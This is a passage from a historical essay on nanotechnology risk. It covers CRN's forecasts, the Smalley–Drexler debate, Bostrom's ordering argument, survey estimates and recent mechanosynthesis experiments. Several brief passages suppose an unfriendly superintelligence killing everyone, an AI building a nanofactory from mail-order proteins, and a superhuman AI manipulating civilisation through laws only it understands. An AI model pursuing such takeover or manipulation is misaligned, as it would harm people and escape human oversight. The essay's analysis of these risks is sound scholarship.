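He illustrated this with a future in which CRN's plans succeed. A well-meaning international consortium develops molecular manufacturing, prevents accidents, builds defences against malicious replicators, and gives the public ready-made nanoblocks instead of unrestricted factories. Powerful computers still spread, because they are among the first and safest-looking products. Then somebody uses them to build an unfriendly AI, and everyone dies. This is a strong objection to CRN's programme because CRN itself expected nanofactories to make computers extremely cheap. Its proposed safeguards covered weapons and factories but not computers.

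Yudkowsky also doubted the usual plan of building defences against nanotechnology before anyone built the weapons. He wrote that defence tends to need more sophisticated technology than attack, and that guns came centuries before bullet-proof vests. *The End of Humanity*, Reason magazine's report on a July 2008 conference in Oxford, reports that Phoenix also said offence looked a lot easier, since there are many more ways to destroy things than to defend them.

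In 2002 Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion about which technology should come first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually anyway. If it came early, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology research, shortening the dangerous gap between the first replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. If that was the safest route to superintelligence, nanotechnology might be worth having first because it would make uploading much easier.

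Bostrom kept this order in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a civilisation that develops nanotechnology first has to survive two dangerous transitions instead of the one it would face if it developed superintelligence first. By then he was more doubtful about uploading, partly because a world that achieved it might still face the transition to AI afterwards. He also recognised that if superintelligence came later, there would be more time to learn how to control it.

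Suppose nanotechnology and AI each bring a 5 per cent risk of extinction when they arrive. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75 per cent. If AI comes first, and AI that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 5 per cent. But if hurrying AI raised its own risk above 9.75 per cent, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first. The case for AI first therefore depends on how much safer extra time would make AI.

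Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty by asking for Friendly AI first. Few people would object to that, but a government or company that chooses to build AI sooner can't be sure it will turn out Friendly. CRN also had a practical reason to care less about the ideal order. It expected nanofactories within a decade or two, and if they were coming first anyway, somebody had to prepare for them.

### The Oxford survey

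The Future of Humanity Institute organised the Oxford conference, where Yudkowsky spoke about AI and Treder and Phoenix followed with molecular manufacturing. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results of an informal questionnaire circulated there. Participants, mostly academics who studied one or another of the risks, gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers.

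| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as tied for the most likely cause of extinction, but thought the weapons were more likely than AI to cause a smaller disaster. The median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to stop before killing everyone. The low estimates for nanotechnology accidents agree with CRN's ranking of grey goo well below deliberate use.

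Oddly, participants gave nanotechnology weapons a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction but gave all wars together only 4 per cent. They may have been thinking of terrorists or lone attackers, as Bostrom had in 2002, in which case the survey supports CRN's fear of war less than it first seems to. Or they may have been inconsistent, which is easy when guessing such small probabilities.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when a questionnaire splits it into named parts. They did not report how many people replied. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do, and this conference had both CRN and Yudkowsky on the programme. The survey is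 decent evidence that this community took the two risks about equally seriously in 2008, but weak evidence of how large either risk is.

### Hall's case for hurrying

J. Storrs Hall, who expected both technologies, worried more about delay than catastrophe. He became president of the Foresight Institute around the start of 2009 and broadened its work to include AI. On CRN's blog, Phoenix welcomed the change but wondered whether Foresight would now pay more attention to the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Hall replied in Foresight's *Prometheus* that by far the greatest danger he saw was that nanotechnology "won't be developed soon enough", and that the wrong people might develop it as a result.

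His first argument was medical. An oxygen tent had arguably saved his life when he was two, and a heart-lung machine had saved his father's at a hospital that had lacked one a year earlier. He also imagined early humans convening panels to study fire. They could have foreseen burns, because they had seen forest fires, but not engines or moon rockets. If they had decided on that evidence, they would have wrongly rejected fire.

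Hall was right that delay can lead to deaths, and that people can usually imagine a new technology's dangers more easily than its benefits. But fire is a convenient example, because if a careless early human burned down a forest, people elsewhere would survive to learn from the mistake. CRN was worried about mistakes that might leave nobody able to learn from them. CRN shared Hall's worry that the wrong people might develop the technology first, which was a large part of its own case against abandoning it.

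### Nanotechnology as something AI would build

Over the next decade, AI became the dominant concern. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler recalled that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and said that "now it's the other way around."

Yudkowsky continued to use nanotechnology as an example of what an AI could do. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described almost the same route through mail-order proteins, this time ending in a "first-stage nanofactory". The first step looked more realistic by then because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but designing proteins that assemble into a programmable factory is much harder. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jim Rutt's *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman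 AI Would Kill Us All*, a podcast interview, covers the book's claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a top global priority. Like Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, their case does not depend on nanofactories.

Other writers treat AI as the first of many inventions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. It treats AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and new ways of concentrating power as separate challenges. The last two are close to CRN's fears of war and dictatorship, but in the paper AI research produces the dangerous technology.

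### Why nanotechnology fell in the rankings

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours publishes a list of the problems it thinks most need more people, and has ranked AI at the top since 2016. In 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, it called atomically precise manufacturing, its name for molecular manufacturing, a "potential highest priority area". Its profile of the problem now has the weaker label "Sometimes recommended", and the subject is not on its main list. Much of the profile's reasoning comes from Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). Snodin did much of this work at the Future of Humanity Institute and finished it at the research group Rethink Priorities.

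Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible even in principle at 20 to 70 per cent. His definition was slightly broader than CRN's and included other nanoscale machinery with similar abilities. He did not think AI was clearly more likely, and suggested that Drexler's ideas were arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than machine learning was for human-level AI. That comparison looks much weaker now, since machine learning has advanced very quickly and nobody has built a nanofactory.

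Timing counted more heavily against nanotechnology. Snodin guessed that it had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, mostly through AI. He put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 at 16 per cent. He multiplied this by a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and a 40 per cent chance that AI would deliver it in time, which gives about 3 per cent. He gave nanotechnology only a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving without transformative AI first. He called all these numbers unstable, and 16 per cent now looks low. Raising it to 80 per cent and keeping his other figures gives a 16 per cent chance that nanotechnology arrives after transformative AI by 2040. Faster progress in AI therefore makes nanofactories more likely, but it also weakens the case for preparing for them separately. 80,000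 Hours notes that work done today might be irrelevant if automated research ends up developing the technology.

Snodin also expected years of obvious warning signs, such as new companies and a growing academic field, so most of the preparation could wait. CRN feared that the world would have very little warning, but it was worried about what would happen after the first fabricator, while Snodin was talking mainly about the long period before it. They could both be right, in which case it would make sense to keep a few people watching the field and to have plans ready before anyone builds a fabricator.

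The two risks differ much less in severity. Snodin thought advanced nanotechnology had about a 70 per cent chance of very dramatic effects if it arrived within twenty years and before transformative AI. It might put weapons of mass destruction within reach of ordinary people, or give states weapons more dangerous than nuclear ones. It might also give states weapons that were more useful than nuclear ones and less likely to end civilisation. He was unsure whether it would be good or bad overall. He tentatively expected one of its earliest important effects to be better computers that brought transformative AI sooner, which is close to what both CRN and Yudkowsky had said in 2008. 80,000 Hours thinks an existential threat from AI or nuclear weapons is more likely than one from nanotechnology.

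Neglect is the one consideration that clearly favours nanotechnology. The 80,000 Hours profile cites an estimate of about one full-time worker on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. The first few people in a neglected field can often do the most valuable work, and Snodin wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years. But he conceded that they would have no tangible interventions to carry out yet. For a researcher equally suited to nanotechnology, AI and biological risks, he would have ranked nanotechnology a bit below the other two.

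The gap has probably widened since then, though not because anyone has re-examined nanotechnology and found it safer. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the group reorganised its list around the possibility of human-level AI by 2030. It replaced its profile on stable totalitarianism with one on small groups using AI to seize power. Since April 2025 it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its view of molecular manufacturing rests mainly on older research.

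## Forecasts, feasibility and what became of CRN, 2003 to 2026

The table gives the founders' main forecasts of when nanofactories would arrive. They come from Phoenix's 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, the 2008 chapter by Phoenix and Treder, and Treder's *The Magnitude of Risk* (2008), an essay on climate change.

| Forecast | Condition | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2003: within thirty years, perhaps ten | None | 2033, perhaps 2013 |
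| Phoenix and Treder, 2008: technically plausible before 2020 | A programme of $100 million to $1 billion, starting around 2010 | 2020 |
| Phoenix and Treder, 2008: fairly easy and cheap to develop | None | Well before 2030 |
| Treder, November 2008: twenty years at most, perhaps ten or less | None | 2028, perhaps 2018 |

Only one of these forecasts depended on somebody paying for a large programme. Phoenix and Treder considered a delay until 2040 or 2050, but wrote that so long a delay "does not seem plausible". They expected other technologies to have achieved many of the same things by then. They acknowledged that opinions varied widely, but said the nanotechnologists who had studied the subject most closely tended to give the shortest estimates. That is weak support for a short estimate, because people who expect a technology soon are more likely to spend years studying it.

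Phoenix's 2003 article also made two shorter-term predictions. He wrote that development would "surely become a priority within a few years", and he thought that by about 2013 laboratories around the world would be developing the technology, if it was not already widely available.

### Smalley and Drexler

The best-known critic of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world", a line that Freitas and Merkle quote in their survey. He argued that a machine would have to hold several atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

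Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which led to the *Drexler Smalley Debate* in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. In the letter, Drexler wrote that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. They would work more like enzymes, or like ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins. The machine would bring a reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react by ordinary chemistry.

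Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which would severely limit what such a machine could make. The Foresight Institute took this as a concession that precise chemistry was possible without fingers. Phoenix had already partly answered the point about water in his 2003 article, noting that cells make minerals such as magnetite and silica. This is a fair counterexample, though making a grain of magnetite falls far short of making a diamond motor.

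Drexler showed that the argument about fingers did not apply to his proposal, but not that the proposal would work. None of the experts Open Philanthropy later consulted suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

### Moriarty and Phoenix

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probe microscopes, raised a more practical objection. The physicist Richard Jones had reported Moriarty's doubts on his blog, Soft Machines, and Phoenix wrote to ask for details. Moriarty answered with an eight-page letter criticising Freitas's scheme for the first steps in building diamond-like structures. The correspondence, which Jones posted on Soft Machines, ran to 56 pages.

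In *Quotations for the week*, on Soft Machines, Jones described the kind of procedure under debate. A machine removes the protective covering from one point on a surface, fetches a building block, bonds it there and covers the point again. This works only if the surrounding atoms stay in place, but on many surfaces, atoms with unused bonds shift and pair up with their neighbours. This shift, which physicists call reconstruction, can leave the next block without a suitable place to go. Jones concluded that surface physics would limit the choice of materials.

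Moriarty remained sceptical, but mainly of the broader claims. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he credited Drexler with a "careful and clever choice" of system in *Nanosystems*, and he thought Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal. But he could not see why anyone thought the same methods would extend to practically every element. This objection applied less to CRN's nanofactory, which would have worked mostly in carbon, although a factory confined to a few materials could not make "almost anything".

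### The National Academies report

The US Congress asked the National Academies to examine the question as part of a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. In February 2005, at the review committee's request, CRN presented an early version of *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*. In it, Phoenix described three milestones: digital control of precise molecular assembly, machinery that could build more of itself, and the ability to combine that machinery's output into large products. He thought researchers had almost reached the first, and that "a set of fairly short steps" might lead from there to a useful manufacturing technology.

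The committee devoted four pages of its 2006 report to the subject. As Open Philanthropy noted in its 2015 review, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future factories could do. The committee wrote that the attainable range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Phoenix had to assume values for all of these in his nanofactory design, so the committee's doubts also applied to CRN's doubling times.

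The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a post on the Foresight Institute's blog, called this "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". It was also more favorable to CRN's side than a British Royal Society report, which had found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy noted that the Royal Society had spent only two pages on the idea and seemed to be discussing Drexler's older assemblers. The American committee endorsed part of CRN's request for research, but its findings did not support a deadline of ten or fifteen years.

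### A large programme, nine years late

Little funding for molecular manufacturing followed. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes of an interview for Open Philanthropy, Phoenix estimated that relevant work was receiving about $1 million a year, assuming there was no secret project. At that rate, even the smallest programme in the 2008 forecast would have taken a century to pay for. Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort in 2015, when the US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in general.

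The forecast for 2020 never got a fair test because nobody met its condition. Phoenix's two predictions from 2003 were unconditional, and both were wrong. They matter more to CRN's argument, because CRN had said that armies would want the technology so badly that somebody was bound to develop it.

Phoenix blamed the lack of money partly on scepticism and partly on politics. He said that working on the subject had damaged scientists' careers since the mid-1990s, and that leaders of the American nanotechnology programme had opposed it for fear that talk of its dangers would cost them funding. C&EN reported that Smalley had worried about public support. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. He told Open Philanthropy that roughly $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. CRN had thought that a similar sum, near the bottom of its range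 of cost estimates, might be enough to develop a nanofactory.

A programme of that size eventually began in Ottawa. In *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, the Government of Canada (2019) announced C$40 million of public money for a C$220 million project at CBN Nano Technologies, a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company. The Bank Note Company makes banknotes and passports, and wanted security features that forgers could not copy. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project would last five years. Its budget was worth about US$170 million, within the range that Phoenix and Treder had specified. Freitas and Merkle helped to plan the research. In 2008 CRN had allowed about ten years between the start of such a programme and the first nanofactory, which would mean 2029, counting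 from 2019.

### Building with single atoms, 2025 and 2026

The Ottawa team has published the best evidence so far on mechanosynthesis. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope passes a sharp tip over a surface, and its users rarely know the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their moving probe is a silicon chip with a flat top, and tall molecules stand on the surface facing it. Each molecule can be used both to image the chip and to change it.

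To use one of these tools, the team removes an iodine atom that caps the molecule, exposing a reactive carbon end. They line this end up with a chosen atom on the chip, set the voltage to zero and push the two together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper with each attempt until something happens. In 27 of 28 trials, the tool pulled off a single hydrogen atom.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add atoms. Working at four degrees above absolute zero, they placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, then added more pairs on top to make chains of four. Building two of these chains side by side took four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake.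 The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

These experiments help to settle the older arguments. Smalley was right that stickiness is a problem, but chemists can design around it. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. With that many attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

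Moriarty's concern about surfaces has held up better. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms moved by themselves and formed a new pair across the gap. Cowie and colleagues got much better results by covering the silicon with hydrogen and exposing only the sites where they wanted carbon. They concluded that control depends as much on preparing the surface as on choosing the tool.

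This is still very far from a nanofactory. One of Phoenix's nanoblocks contains up to 1.4 billion atoms. Placing them in pairs would take up to about 700 million transfers, and the most reliable transfer in Cowie's sequence failed twice in 73 attempts. Each tool delivers only one pair of atoms before the team moves to a fresh molecule, whereas Phoenix's fabricator would have to reload itself continually. Researchers have arguably reached his first milestone on a tiny scale, about twenty years after he thought it was close, but not the second, because the microscope doesn't build any of its own parts.

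Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, reasonably called the work "another step closer" to molecular assemblers but not yet a breakthrough. Automation may speed up the next steps, and Phoenix wrote in 2005 that it would become crucial as the chemistry improved. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. Such automation would save a great deal of labour, but a nanofactory also needs more reliable reactions and reusable tools.

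Treder's outer limit of twenty years ends in November 2028. The 2008 chapter's claim that development would be fairly easy and cheap well before 2030 already looks wrong, given what a well-funded team has achieved in seven years. Phoenix's thirty years last until 2033. AI might speed up the research enough for that forecast to come true, but nothing in the laboratory results suggests that a nanofactory is close. The slow progress supports Jones's view that the science was a large part of the difficulty, although the Ottawa results suggest that money helped.

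### CRN after 2008

Treder ran CRN for six years, and his departure as its head was a serious loss for so small an organisation. By February 2010 he was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, and sat on CRN's advisory board, according to the biography that accompanies his *Opening Remarks* (2010).

Phoenix still appeared as CRN's director of research in the 2014 interview notes. A year later, Open Philanthropy listed the finances of three small organisations in the field. The Foresight Institute had taken in $814,135 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing $2,194, while CRN's entry was "Not available".

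CRN's website was still online on 1 June 2020, when the Internet Archive saved a copy of the page with Phoenix's 2005 paper. The page still included a request for donations and an advertisement for the scenario series, marked "New!" although the series was by then thirteen years old. This does not establish that CRN was still active, and it is unclear when it stopped its work or whether it ever formally closed.

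### The founders' later views

In his climate essay, written while he still ran CRN, Treder wanted governments to develop molecular manufacturing "as quickly as possible" because it might offer a short cut to controlling global warming. One idea was a mass of tiny balloons with adjustable mirrors. He also wanted half of all public nanotechnology money spent on studying the technology's implications, compared with the 5 per cent that the American programme had set aside. Half of the 2015 budget would have been about $750 million, far more than CRN's thirty studies could have needed.

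This put more weight on speed than CRN's earlier call to develop the technology as fast as was safe. Treder still listed economic disruption and an arms race among the risks. He wrote that unforeseen technical problems might prevent nanofactories, or political objections might delay them for twenty years, so to limit climate change he also called for energy conservation, international agreements on emissions and a crash programme of clean energy. This was more cautious than the 2008 chapter, which had dismissed a long delay as implausible.

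Phoenix was becoming more doubtful about regulation. In an interview that October, he and the podcast host Stephen Euin Cobb (2008) discussed why molecular manufacturing might be impossible to regulate. Phoenix also suggested that a superhuman AI might manipulate civilisation through its laws, which had become so complicated that only the AI would understand them. This worry about AI is more specific than any in the 2008 chapter.

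By 2014 Phoenix had changed his mind about who should develop the technology, though he was still most afraid of an arms race or a pre-emptive strike. He still thought attack would be much easier than defence, and gave GiveWell the example of mosquito-like machines that could inject a poison. He also saw some grounds for hope, because people had not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and petrol had proved much less dangerous than a description of it might suggest.

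He compared two ways development might happen. A government could run a secret crash programme, which might take as little as ten years and give no warning, since it could avoid hiring famous scientists whose absence people would notice. Alternatively, "makers", meaning hobbyists and academics, could work in public and improve the technology piece by piece. He thought the second was safer because it would be gradual, have no military component and be less likely to give one country a decisive lead. GiveWell recorded this view as "a reversal from his previous position".

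The notes do not describe the earlier position, but it was probably his tentative support in 2003 for a single international programme. The reversal was therefore from central control to open development, since he had not been recommending a secret national project. CRN had already begun to move towards open development by 2006.

Phoenix preferred makers partly because he expected them to achieve little. He thought that, given a well-designed project to start from, they had a reasonable chance of building objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, using tools that could not yet multiply exponentially. A nanofactory would need more money and coordination than they had. If they eventually built one, the problem of many people having dangerous factories would return. Phoenix recognised this, and wanted a group of experts to consider whether the technology was too dangerous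 to develop in the open.

The Ottawa project fits neither of Phoenix's two paths. It is a company with government money that publishes its methods and names its funders. His fear of a project that nobody notices does not apply to it, but a government could now use those methods as a starting point for a secret project.
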